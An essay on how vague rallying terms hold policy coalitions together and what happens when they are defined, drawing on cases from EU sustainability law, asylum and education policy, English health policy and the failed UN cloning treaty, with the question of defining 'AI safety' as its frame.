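# When defining a vague rallying term breaks a policy coalition, and whether AI safety should define its own

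## How one vague word can hold a coalition together

Political coalitions often bring together groups with different aims under a rallying term, a word or phrase that each group understands in its own way. A tenants' union, a group for the families of murder victims and a prisoners' charity can all sincerely march for "justice", even though the tenants want lower rents, the families want longer sentences and the charity wants shorter ones. "Safety" works in much the same way when people talk about artificial intelligence (AI). A parent may want chatbots that do not harm teenagers, while some researchers want to be sure that AI does not wipe out humanity.

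Rallying terms often end up in laws, budgets and the names of institutions, and then somebody usually has to define them. A definition can drive supporters away, though it may also attract new ones. If the term stays undefined, other people may divert the law or programme to their own ends, capture it, or leave it without effect. Whether advocates of AI safety should define their own term depends on how the net loss of support from defining it compares with the harm from leaving it vague.

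### Conflationary alliances

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch calls a coalition like the march a conflationary alliance, one that is large because its members attach different meanings to the same valued word. To conflate two concepts is to treat them as one. In *Conflationary Alliances*, the first in a series of online essays, Critch points out that people with different notions of justice still agree that something called justice is very good, so they can fight for it together. He suspects that "safety" and "alignment" (roughly, getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) work the same way.

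Each group on the march hears "justice matters" in its own sense, agrees, and assumes the others agree with it. Each additional meaning of the word brings in people who would not have joined for the other meanings, so the alliance grows with the number of concepts its members conflate. If a member proposes to write down that justice means lower rents, the families and the charity discover that they have been marching for something they never asked for, and the alliance splits into factions, each behind a more precise term. Anyone who wants to keep the alliance together therefore has a reason not to define the word. Critch thinks some people avoid defining it deliberately and others out of habit or inertia. Alliances that keep their word vague also tend to last longer, so the old ones still around are those whose words have proved hard to clarify.

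Critch concedes that part of this is a tautology. If clarifying the word would destroy the alliance, and the alliance still exists, then nobody has clarified the word. But clarifying the word may not destroy the alliance. People who find out that they mean different things can keep working together because their demands coincide for now, or at least do not conflict, and in that case their alliance does not depend on confusion. Critch seems to assume this in his own practice, since he says he tries to build on a conflation only where he would be willing to tell everyone that they may mean different things and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously.

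Critch's evidence concerns a different word, "consciousness". *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) describes long conversations he had from about 2008 to 2018 with dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI or mathematics, about what they meant by the word. He asked whether they were conscious and how they could tell, then pressed them to describe what they had noticed. When they offered near-synonyms such as "awareness", he pushed back, often several times, until they described parts and processes. He remembers roughly thirty of these conversations and lists seventeen different answers, none from more than about three people. The answers included the mind's ability to examine itself, the sense of where one's limbs are, pleasure and pain, and being awake. With one exception, he recalls all of them valuing whatever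 they described. When he told people what the others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised.

This evidence is thin, as Critch admits. He took few notes, reports from memory, and suspects that he remembers an answer better if more than one person gave it. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong marked the essay down because its method does not support its conclusion, but still thought that something like a conflationary alliance probably surrounds the word, because people attach so much moral importance to it. The style of questioning is a specific reason for doubt, because two people can mean the same thing by "consciousness" and still give different answers when pressed to explain how it works, much as two people who mean the same thing by "inflation" can disagree about what causes it.

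Even if the meanings vary as widely as Critch thinks, the interviews would show how such an alliance could form but give very little evidence about how one breaks. Critch reports that people were surprised by the differences, but not that anyone who learned of them stopped agreeing that conscious beings matter.

The essay's most useful passage for policy is an imagined conversation over a pork chop. Bob tells Alice that she should not eat pigs because they are conscious. Alice replies that scientists have no agreed account of consciousness and that she believes only humans have it, and she keeps eating. Because the word is vague, she can keep the principle that conscious beings deserve protection without applying it to pigs. A company could do the same with a law that required products to be "safe" without defining the word.

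### What scholars had already written

Scholars had already studied how these alliances behave, under other names, when Critch wrote in *Conflationary Alliances* that he had found no such work and hoped readers would correct him if it existed. *Ideas as coalition magnets* (2016), by the policy scholars Béland and Cox, describes how an ambiguous idea can bring together groups that would otherwise have different interests. In their account, a coalition magnet also needs a policy entrepreneur, somebody with the power and skill to build a coalition with the idea. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. Critch's account differs mainly in that an alliance can grow without anybody intending it.

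*Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*, by Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, summarises an example of deliberate vagueness from the political scientist Nicolas Jabko. In the 1980s the European Commission, the executive of what is now the European Union, relaunched European integration around "the market". Different constituencies could attach different beliefs to that word, and the Commission used this to win them over one by one.

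The boundary object is an older idea from the study of science. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced it in 1989 in an article about a natural history museum in California, where amateur collectors, trappers, administrators and zoologists worked with the same specimens and maps without first agreeing on a common purpose. A boundary object is structured enough for every group to recognise but flexible enough for each to use in its own way. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello apply the term to policy ideas. The museum is a useful corrective to Critch because nobody there had to be confused; a trapper could know that the zoologist wanted the skin for a different reason.

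In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a different kind of term, the essentially contested concept. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. People use these terms to praise complicated things, and they disagree sincerely, with no end in sight, about which use is right. They know they are in a dispute, whereas most of the people Critch interviewed were surprised to learn of one. Members who are confused about a word learn something from a definition. But if they already contest the word, the definition becomes part of the dispute, and those who lose will probably go on claiming the word.

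"Vague" also covers two conditions that Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello distinguish. An idea can be unclear, so that nobody can say what it requires, which leads to misunderstanding and can make conflicts worse. Or it can be polysemic, with several related meanings, so that different people can each find one that suits their situation. "Justice" on the march is polysemic because one group means fair rents and another means fair sentences, and each could say fairly precisely what it wants. A polysemic word can therefore be divided into meanings it already has, while anyone who defines a merely unclear word has to invent a meaning.

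### Two words in the European Union

Having several meanings is not enough for an idea to secure agreement. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello compare two cases in which the European Commission tried to unite the member states around such an idea. It succeeded with "Europe of Knowledge" in education and failed with "Solidarity" in asylum policy.

Member states had long guarded their control of education, but at a summit in Lisbon in March 2000 they endorsed common objectives and benchmarks. They would pursue these through the Open Method of Coordination, in which governments compare results and review one another's policies without passing binding law. The Commission presented this as building a Europe of Knowledge, and governments interpreted the phrase according to their needs. Germany and France associated it with skills and youth unemployment, Finland with jobs in information technology,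 Greece with employability but also citizenship and linguistic diversity, and Italy and Ireland with lifelong learning. The Commission tied the "quality" of education to competitiveness but never defined "quality".

Germany and the Netherlands resisted because they feared intrusion into their school systems, and the plan's supporters had to say repeatedly that they wanted "convergence and not harmonisation". But cooperation followed, and it produced, among other things, a common framework for comparing qualifications and a programme of shared goals for 2010 that governments later extended to 2020.

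The asylum case also began well. The EU's Dublin regulation makes one country responsible for each asylum claim. In practice this is usually the country where the person first entered, so the burden falls on states at the southern border. From 2008 the Commission promoted "solidarity" with those states, and in 2011 it offered governments a "flexible toolbox" of money, technical help and refugee relocation to choose from. In March 2012 the member states' ministers adopted this language.

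Then more than a million people arrived in 2015, and governments had to decide who would take them. The southern states understood solidarity as compulsory relocation. The Visegrád states of central Europe took it to mean help in keeping unwanted migrants out and sending them back quickly. The northern states would consider relocation if the border states first applied the existing rules properly. By then the Commission had tied the word to a proposal for mandatory relocation. It later withdrew the proposal and spoke of "flexible" and "practical" solidarity, but some governments now took solidarity of any kind to mean relocation by stealth.

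Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello attribute the difference to trust and to the structure of the negotiations. In education, governments trusted the Commission as an honest broker, and a voluntary procedure gave them room to talk, learn what others wanted and conclude that coordination would serve their own interests. In asylum policy, governments treated one another as adversaries and saw any gain for another state as a loss to themselves. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello rightly call their cases illustrative and their findings preliminary, since a simpler explanation fits the same facts. The education agreement required little of governments. Finland could keep using the term to mean information technology and Greece could keep using it to mean citizenship, because the voluntary procedure never forced them to choose. Relocation required particular countries to take in particular people. Trust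 may have mattered, but the difference in stakes would produce much the same pattern, and two cases are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

It is also hard to blame the breakdown on fixing the meaning of "solidarity". The governments' interests conflicted before 2008 and, on this account, remained largely the same throughout. The toolbox hid the conflict for a few years. Linking the word to relocation seems to have spoiled it, so that it no longer worked even after the Commission went back to being vague.

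### How coalitions break, and what "splitting" can mean

Critch writes of alliances breaking up into factions but doesn't specify how bad the break is. Political scientists who study coalitions distinguish three ways they break down. A coalition fractures when conflict inside it grows and its members begin to coordinate in separate patterns. It splinters when former allies stop working together entirely and form competing coalitions. It dissolves when it disappears from the policy field. The asylum case looks most like a fracture, since the blocs kept negotiating in the same Council, however badly. A movement that fractures over a definition can still get its law passed, but if it splinters, the former allies may spend their effort fighting each other.

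Much of this research belongs to a tradition that sees shared belief systems as what holds coalitions together, a view Béland and Cox attribute to the political scientist Paul Sabatier. By that standard, a coalition that shares only a word is already weak, and defining the word might strengthen what remains of the coalition. *The Coalition Ceiling* (Bobo 2026) describes the trade-off in general terms. The ceiling is the widest range of actors who can align with a movement's narrative before it loses coherence. Bobo proposes that the ceiling arises because, when a movement specifies its moral claim and says who is responsible for the problem, its members draw closer together but some potential allies feel that their own identity is under attack and turn away. This is still a hypothesis, which Bobo offers as a set of propositions to test.

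The harm to the coalition may also depend on how someone splits the term. They can label each meaning and keep them all, fix one meaning and exclude the rest, or adopt a new name for one meaning and leave the old word to anyone who wants it.

All three appear in the recent history of "prevention" in English health policy, the running example in *How should policy actors respond to buzzwords?* (Richardson, Durose and colleagues, 2025). Almost everyone in health care favours prevention, a word that covers everything from tackling the social causes of illness to telling people to eat better. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, divided it into three levels: stopping disease before it occurs (primary), catching it early (secondary) and managing it well enough to keep patients from returning to hospital (tertiary). In eight focus groups with 61 people from the health and care system,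 administrators welcomed this because they could now track spending by level and use an official definition to help justify it.

Some of the system's leaders were less happy with Whitty's definition. It focused mostly on secondary prevention, and they thought it was drawing support there at the expense of primary prevention, the more radical aim, which stayed ambiguous. Nobody had excluded primary prevention, but defining one meaning more clearly than the others can amount to choosing it. A few people in frontline and voluntary services, one of whom said "I just hate this word prevention," wanted to drop the word and use more precise language.

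Richardson and colleagues expect that an authoritative definition would risk splintering support, since people support a broad idea partly because they have defined it for themselves. They also report that where nobody defined prevention, senior staff complained that organisations were relabelling their existing work as "preventive" to meet targets. The focus groups can illustrate these risks but not measure them, and they do not show that anyone stopped supporting prevention because of Whitty's three levels.

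Of the three acts, fixing one meaning should do the most damage, since some members openly lose the right to use the word in their own sense. It also requires an authority that others will obey, such as a minister or a regulator. Richardson and colleagues stress that settling an ambiguous word depends more on power than on dictionaries. Adopting a new name needs no such authority and leaves the old coalition intact, but the people who adopt it start with only the supporters who follow them and lose the goodwill attached to the old word. Critch has favoured this course for AI, with "existential safety" as the separate name for preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

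## Sustainability: from a shared slogan to the European Union's list of green investments

Béland and Cox give sustainability as an example of a coalition magnet. For about thirty years, almost any government or company could adopt the word. In 2020, the European Union (EU) gave "environmentally sustainable" a legal definition, and within a year some of the groups helping to work out the details had stopped taking part.

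### A definition with room for everyone

The modern meaning of sustainability comes from *Our Common Future*, a 1987 report by a United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, then prime minister of Norway. The report defined sustainable development as development that "meets the needs of the present" without "compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs".

This brought together people who had been at odds. In the 1970s many environmentalists in rich countries had argued that economic growth would have to stop, and governments of poor countries suspected that their countries would be the ones to stay poor. The commission gave priority to the needs of the world's poor and thought that meeting them required growth, but it also accepted that the environment sets limits. Companies could support the idea too, since they could keep growing as long as they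 grew differently. More than 170 governments endorsed sustainable development at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. In 2015 all 193 members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty and economic growth as well as oceans and the climate.

So the term had a definition almost from the start, and the definition attracted supporters instead of driving them away, because it left the hard questions open. "Needs" could mean clean water or a second car, and the present generation could be obliged to hand on the same forests or only the same standard of living.

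### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists disagreed on that last question. They call machines, buildings and roads manufactured capital, and they call forests, fish stocks, minerals and a stable climate natural capital. Weak sustainability allows a society to replace natural capital with manufactured capital, as long as their total value does not fall. Strong sustainability does not allow this substitution, so the society has to maintain its natural capital separately.

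Suppose an island has a fishery worth €60 million and buildings worth €40 million. The islanders overfish until the fishery is worth €30 million, and they spend the proceeds on a hotel worth €35 million. They pass the weak test because their total capital has risen from €100 million to €105 million, but fail the strong one because their natural capital has halved.

Robert Solow, the best-known economist on the weak side, argued that we owe our descendants the capacity to live well, not any particular fish or forest. Herman Daly, on the strong side, thought the two kinds of capital usually need each other, since a fishing boat is not worth much without fish. The islanders' hotel may lose its value if the guests came for the fishing, and money may not bring back a collapsed fish stock. But the strong rule is hard to follow if it covers everything, because it would forbid a poor country to mine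 its copper even to pay for schools. Many defenders of strong sustainability therefore apply it only to "critical" natural capital, which nothing can replace, such as a stable climate.

The economist Wilfred Beckerman rejected both versions in 1994. He found the strong one morally unacceptable because it could put preserving nature ahead of the needs of very poor people. He thought the weak one was pointless because it added nothing to the ordinary economic aim of making people as well off as possible over time.

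The academic dispute did not disturb the political coalition. The academics had given each meaning its own adjective, so both sides kept the word, and no permit or subsidy depended on which side was right. A government could sell its oil and invest the money, as Norway does, while strictly protecting its rarest birds, and call both policies sustainable. The coalition may have survived because people can learn what divides them and still work together, or because most members never heard of the dispute. If most never heard of it, we can learn little from the coalition's survival about what happens when members have to face their differences.

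### What EU law requires

The EU's definition could not go unnoticed in the same way, because it would affect investment. In 2020 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Taxonomy Regulation. It set up a classification of economic activities to steer investment towards a climate-neutral EU by 2050. Large companies and many investment funds have to report how much of their business or portfolio qualifies as sustainable, and investors can act on the figures. The regulation does not ban any activity or require anyone to invest in one.

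According to the law firm Linklaters' commentary *EU General Court upholds Commission’s classification of nuclear energy and natural gas*, an activity must meet four conditions. It must contribute substantially to at least one of the EU's environmental objectives, which include limiting climate change and protecting biodiversity. It must do no significant harm to any of them. The company must respect minimum safeguards, mainly on labour and human rights. The activity must also satisfy "technical screening criteria", the detailed thresholds for each kind of activity.

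A hydroelectric dam, for example, might contribute substantially to limiting climate change and still fail to qualify because it kills the fish in its river. The rule against significant harm resembles strong sustainability, since a gain for the climate cannot make up for the harm to the river.

Much of the practical meaning lies in the thresholds, which the legislators left to the European Commission to set in "delegated acts". Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block one, so a member who stays away in effect votes for the Commission. An expert group called the Platform on Sustainable Finance advises the Commission on the criteria. Its members came from the public and private sectors and included several campaigning non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

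The regulation explicitly excluded only power generation from solid fossil fuels such as coal, and left the status of gas and nuclear power open. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and Austria has opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, so leaving the question open probably made the law easier to pass. It also meant the Commission would have to settle the argument later.

### Wood, gas and nuclear power

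The first fight was over wood as well as gas. In early 2021 a draft of the first climate criteria reached the press, and on 31 March five NGOs and four experts on the Platform warned the Commission that they might "reconsider" their contribution. The NGOs were the conservation groups WWF and BirdLife Europe, the clean-transport group Transport & Environment, the environmental standards group ECOS, and BEUC, which represents consumer organisations. Genicot reported in *EU taxonomy, nine NGOs and experts threaten to leave Platform* that they wanted the Commission to leave gas, forestry and bioenergy out of the act, and to take more time to find "adequate and credible climate criteria" for the last two. Otherwise, they wrote, the taxonomy would become a tool for greenwashing (making something look greener than it is) instead of the promised "gold standard" against it.

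The Commission presented its criteria on 21 April. They covered 13 sectors that produce nearly 80% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. The Commission put off its decision on gas and nuclear power but went ahead with forestry and bioenergy. That evening WWF announced that it was suspending its participation in the Platform, and the other four NGOs did the same. They objected that the criteria classed industrial logging and the burning of trees and crops for energy as sustainable (Simon, 2021, *NGOs walk out on EU green finance group over forestry, bioenergy rules*). The Commission promised to reflect on how it developed criteria, but defended the ones it had presented as "the best possible package at this current juncture".

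In March 2022 the Commission adopted a second act that admitted gas and nuclear power, under conditions, as "transitional activities". Terra Daily later reported that it did so despite protests from campaigners and dissent within the Commission. Enerdata, an energy research firm, names France, Poland and Romania among the countries that had pressed for the decision.

A new gas plant could qualify if it got its permit by the end of 2030, replaced a dirtier plant, switched entirely to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035, and either emitted less than 270 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour or met an equivalent limit averaged over twenty years. A geothermal plant, by comparison, had to stay below 100 grams, counting emissions over its whole life cycle. A new nuclear plant could qualify only if the country had detailed plans to have a disposal site for high-level radioactive waste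 operating by 2050.

Opponents in Parliament tried to block the act on 6 July 2022 but got only 278 of the 353 votes they needed, with 328 against and 33 abstentions. The voting rule favoured the Commission, but the opponents would also have lost under a simple majority. The act has applied since 1 January 2023.

On 13 September 2022 the five NGOs sent the Commission a letter of resignation from the Platform. BEUC's *NGOs walk out of expert Taxonomy group over lack of independence* (2022) gives their reasons. They accused the Commission of interfering politically in the Platform's work and repeatedly ignoring its recommendations, particularly on forestry, bioenergy, gas and nuclear power. The Commission must by law base the criteria on "conclusive scientific evidence", but in the NGOs' view it had listened to industry lobbyists instead.

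### Austria goes to court

Austria sued the Commission on 7 October 2022, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* (2025), a briefing for Germany's parliament. Luxembourg supported Austria, while nine states, including France, Poland, the Czech Republic and Finland, supported the Commission.

Austria's most interesting argument was that the Commission had no power to decide whether nuclear power counts as sustainable. The EU's legislators cannot delegate the "essential elements" of a law, and Austria maintained that a question this controversial must be one. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, disagreed. According to Linklaters, the court noted that the regulation is neutral between technologies and excludes only solid fossil fuels, so the Commission had stayed within its powers.

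Austria also argued that "transitional" activities had to be carbon-intensive ones that were becoming cleaner, which would exclude nuclear power because it is already low in carbon. The court found nothing in the regulation to support this reading. It held that the Commission had taken enough account of nuclear accidents and radioactive waste, and dismissed Austria's concerns about droughts as too speculative. For gas, it approved of reducing emissions in stages while keeping energy supplies secure.

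The court dismissed the whole case on 10 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the Commission "was entitled to take the view" that some gas and nuclear activities can contribute substantially to limiting climate change. The court allows the Commission wide discretion on such complex scientific and technical questions, so the ruling does not mean the judges decided that gas is sustainable. The court also rejected two other challenges that day, one to the bioenergy criteria by the environmental law group ClientEarth and one by several NGOs that wanted stricter criteria for wind power.

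EREF (2025), a federation of renewable energy producers, called the Austrian judgment "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear". It complained more broadly that the Commission could now settle politically sensitive questions through delegated acts. That description seems fair, although Parliament and the Council had chosen to delegate the criteria and neither had blocked the 2022 act.

Austria has appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher court, according to Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling* (20 November 2025). Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable* reports the government's arguments that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission broke important procedural rules, and that the act governs fundamental questions of policy. The appeal does not suspend the act. It can raise only points of law, so a win for Austria could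 remove the gas and nuclear criteria, but the court would not decide what is sustainable. If the courts annul the act, the Commission will have to fill the gap.

### Why the NGOs left

The NGOs had wanted a definition and had worked on one, so they did not leave because someone had defined the word. Luca Bonaccorsi of Transport & Environment spoke of "years spent trying to build it", and Mathilde Crêpy of ECOS said they had done their best to improve the taxonomy "from within". The five spokespeople whom BEUC quoted wanted a stricter definition and an independent body to write it, and none asked for the term to stay vague.

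Their complaint that the Commission had overridden the experts deserves some skepticism, because groups that lose on substance often complain about procedure. The NGOs first threatened to leave when they saw a draft with criteria they disliked, and the sectors they complained about were the ones where they had lost. They probably would not have resigned if the Commission had ignored expert advice in order to keep gas out. Still, losing repeatedly through a process they had expected to follow the science gave them a reason to stop endorsing it by taking part. As Crêpy put it, "We cannot legitimise the Taxonomy with our presence in the Platform."

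So they left because they found that they had never controlled the definition. But with a definition of this kind, somebody will very likely lose. When sustainability was only a slogan, WWF and a gas company could each use it in their own way. Once the EU had an official list, the label was worth fighting over. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear, Gas Win EU Court Boost in Blow to Green Groups* (2025) reports that activists feared gas and nuclear companies would get "billions of euros of state aid and cheaper private finance". The regulation also gave the decision to one body, the Commission. If the Commission had excluded gas and nuclear power, it would likely have angered France, Poland and the other states that went to court to defend including them.

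This resembles the asylum dispute, where governments could agree on solidarity until they had to decide which of them would take in refugees. Economists had given weak and strong sustainability fairly clear meanings without driving anyone out of the coalition, but the taxonomy added money and a decision that would bind everyone.

### What the definition achieved

The definition lost the taxonomy less support than the walkout suggests. Five NGOs left an advisory group, but only Transport & Environment openly talked of campaigning against the taxonomy. Bonaccorsi said it was time to "convince investors not to follow it". Such a campaign would be a small case of a coalition splintering. Austria and Luxembourg fought the 2022 act in court, but the taxonomy still applies to them. The Commission kept the support of the states that wanted gas or nuclear power on the list, and might have lost some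 of them with stricter criteria.

Companies also began using the taxonomy, and by the Commission's count they reported more than €400 billion of capital spending that met its criteria in the first two years of reporting. That total may include spending that would have happened without the taxonomy, such as a wind farm a company had already planned. Requiring companies to apply the same test was still useful, because investors could now compare them and critics could check their claims.

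The criteria also made disagreements easier to state. Before the taxonomy, a gas company could call its new plant sustainable and an environmentalist could disagree without either saying what would settle the matter. Afterwards, they could argue about whether an emissions limit of 270 grams per kilowatt-hour was too high. Austria could also challenge the criteria in court, although the court left the decision to the Commission.

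Monique Goyens of BEUC made a serious counterargument when the NGOs resigned. She said the taxonomy would financially harm consumers who relied on it, because it had become "a greenwashing tool for climate-harming investments". If she is right about gas, the official definition is worse than a vague slogan in at least one way, because people know to be sceptical when a company calls itself sustainable but may trust an EU label. The harm depends on whether investors read the criteria or only the label. A pension fund can find out that a portfolio contains gas and exclude it, but somebody choosing a savings plan at a bank probably will not.

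The precise definition also created paperwork for companies, which had to check their activities against long technical criteria, and many complained. In February 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the sustainability reporting requirement for most of the companies that faced it. This could undo some of what the taxonomy achieved, because a definition is less useful to investors when few companies have to apply it.

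### Three labels for funds

The EU had treated investment funds more loosely. The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, in force since 2021, requires sellers of financial products to disclose how they consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks and the harm their investments may do. Funds that promote environmental or social characteristics report under Article 8, and funds whose objective is sustainable investment report under Article 9. The regulation defined "sustainable investment" so broadly that fund managers had wide freedom to decide what counted.

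These articles only set rules for disclosure, but in practice they worked as what the law firm Proskauer calls a "quasi-labelling regime". Sellers presented Article 9 funds as dark green and Article 8 funds as light green. In late 2022, after regulators had made clear that an Article 9 fund should hold almost nothing but sustainable investments, managers moved about 300 funds from Article 9 to Article 8, according to the research firm Morningstar. Investors who had bought a dark green fund now owned a light green one, often with much the same shares in it. Vagueness fairly clearly did harm here, because the people selling the funds had been choosing what "sustainable" meant.

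On 20 November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace this system with three voluntary categories: "sustainable", "transition" and "ESG basics". According to Proskauer, at least 70% of a fund's portfolio would generally have to support the strategy of its category. The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in June 2026, and Parliament's economic committee adopted its own in September. Negotiators reached a deal on 19 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products*, 2026).

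*AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes the three categories. "Sustainable" funds contribute to sustainability objectives. "Transition" funds invest in companies or projects with a credible path away from unsustainable activities. "ESG basics" funds consider ESG criteria but do not qualify for either of the other labels. All three must meet the 70% threshold and exclude certain harmful industries. Only funds in one of these categories may make ESG claims in their names and marketing, although the category rules are optional for funds sold solely to professional investors.

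The EU is therefore giving several meanings of "sustainable" their own labels, so that a fund investing in a steelmaker that is cleaning up its furnaces no longer has to claim to be sustainable already. It is also stopping funds that meet none of the standards from using the vocabulary. Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) quotes Simon Harris, Ireland's finance minister, who expects the new categories to make products "more trustworthy and easier to design and sell".

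A separate transition label might have made the earlier dispute over gas less intense. The taxonomy also includes transitional activities, but they count as environmentally sustainable, so anyone who accepted gas as a temporary necessity also had to accept labeling it green. In March 2022, the Platform had suggested an intermediate "amber" class for activities that were neither green nor seriously harmful.

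But people also fight over intermediate labels. Under the November deal, a transition fund may invest in fossil fuel companies if they have a dated plan for cutting emissions in line with the Paris climate agreement, put 20% of their capital spending into activities that meet the taxonomy's criteria, and raise that share over time. Parliament's committee had proposed a similar 20% test in September. Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance, objected that a company might pass by making some green investments while still expanding its fossil fuel business. It wanted companies judged on their whole strategy and spending instead. WWF, still active in the debate, sponsored a press item, EUbusiness' *ECON committee backs smaller SFDR scope* (2026), with a full headline criticising the committee for opening the transition category to fossil fuels.

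Eurosif also noticed that neither the committee nor the governments had included the taxonomy's rule against significant harm in their criteria for "sustainable" funds. If the final text also omits it, EU law will have two standards for the same word. An activity that helps the climate but destroys a river would fail the taxonomy's test, but a fund that holds the company behind it might still be able to call itself sustainable, depending on the fund rules' other exclusions.

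Parliament and the Council still have to approve the deal formally. The rules will apply two years after their publication in the EU's official journal, so funds will not have to follow them before December 2028.

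## Human cloning: the United Nations treaty that failed, 2001 to 2005

Bioethicists often have to write rules for people who disagree about religion and philosophy, even on matters as basic as the definition of death. They usually agree on broad principles and leave the reasons open. In 2001 the United Nations (UN) began trying to negotiate a treaty on human cloning. Nearly every government wanted to ban the birth of cloned babies, but the talks ended without one after more than three years.

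### Agreement without shared reasons

The best-known product of this method is the Belmont Report of 1979. The US Congress had set up a commission on research ethics after the press revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. The commission named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. It did not say which philosophy or religion they rested on. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, later recalled that its members mostly agreed about what researchers should be allowed to do but gave different reasons.

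They had agreed on more than words, because the report tied each principle to a practice. For example, respect for persons requires informed consent. A Catholic and an atheist who disagree about the soul can both check whether a patient consented.

"Human dignity" is a similar phrase in international law. In *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, Arsanjani (2006) recounts how drafters kept it in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Brazil wanted the text to say that God created human beings in his image, and the Chinese delegate replied that his people had other traditions. Eleanor Roosevelt, who led the drafting, said the final wording "left it to each of us to put in our own reason". The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 48 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions.

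The bioethicist Ruth Macklin has called dignity a useless concept that adds nothing to the idea of respect for persons. Diplomats could still use the term as long as they drew the same practical conclusion from it. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity. But governments disagreed about research cloning. The United States thought it violated dignity by destroying embryos, while South Korea thought it could enhance dignity by relieving the suffering of millions.

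To clone a person, scientists would replace the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a cell from that person's body and stimulate the egg to grow into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, they would implant the embryo in a womb to produce a baby. In research cloning (also called therapeutic cloning), they take the embryo apart for stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue.

### From a narrow treaty to a vague declaration

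In August 2001 an Italian embryologist, Severino Antinori, claimed to have lined up 700 couples for an attempt to clone a baby. France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Both countries prohibited research cloning at home, but they left it out of the treaty because they did not think a wider ban could win enough agreement, according to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group. In December the General Assembly set up a committee to consider the narrow treaty.

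A French legal adviser told the UN's legal committee that the proposal had "no bearing on other types of cloning". C-Fam, the campaign group that reported this remark, was unconvinced and headlined its article *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*. Some governments came to agree with C-Fam. Arsanjani lists ten states, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda, that sponsored the 2001 resolution and later opposed its approach.

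By early 2002 the United States was lobbying against the narrow treaty, and by autumn about 40 countries wanted the ban to cover research cloning too. That November the United States persuaded the legal committee to postpone a vote for a year. In 2003 there were two rival drafts. Costa Rica's, with 45 sponsors including the United States, called for a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium's, with 14 sponsors including Britain, China and Japan, would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning.

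On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter until 2005. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Supporters of a total ban had expected to win a vote on their draft. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, France and Germany voted to postpone because they thought negotiations that began with a fight over their purpose would make no progress. A month later the General Assembly moved the next discussion from 2005 to 2004.

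When the two drafts came back in October 2004, the British ambassador said his country would neither negotiate nor sign a total ban. On 19 November the legal committee gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a non-binding declaration, starting from an Italian text. Marc Pecsteen, a Belgian diplomat quoted in Times Higher Education's *UN treaty on human cloning proves unattainable* (2004), said the idea was to find "some general language that we could all live with".

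In February 2005 Belgium proposed that the declaration call on states directly to prohibit reproductive cloning, and to prohibit other forms so far as they were incompatible with human dignity. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005) records that the proposal was defeated, with 52 votes for, 55 against and 42 abstentions. The committee had agreed for three years that reproductive cloning was evil, but it declined to say plainly that states should ban it. Belgium did get a mention of reproductive cloning into the preamble. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

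### Does a narrow ban permit the rest?

Supporters of a total ban refused to treat the two kinds of cloning separately because they thought banning only one would permit the other. Both kinds start with the same embryo, so a treaty that forbade only implanting it would let scientists create it but not let it be born. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that such a treaty would legally require the destruction of embryos. In October 2004 the American delegate said that a ban distinguishing the two kinds would "essentially authorize" creating embryos in order to destroy them, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2005). Italy called the distinction false, and Sierra Leone said that all cloning was reproductive, since it always produced an embryo.

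The argument is legally weak, because banning one practice does not authorise others. A treaty against chemical weapons, for example, does not authorise artillery. Belgium pointed out that its draft neither recommended research cloning nor stopped any state from banning it. A narrow treaty also could not have weakened a worldwide ban on research cloning, because none existed.

The argument is stronger politically. The original Franco-German proposal did not address research cloning, but Belgium's draft listed regulation as an acceptable option, which looks more like approval. A narrow treaty would also have banned the most alarming prospect, a cloned baby, and many governments might then have lost interest in going further. By holding out, supporters of a total ban kept the popular ban on cloning babies tied to the disputed ban on research cloning.

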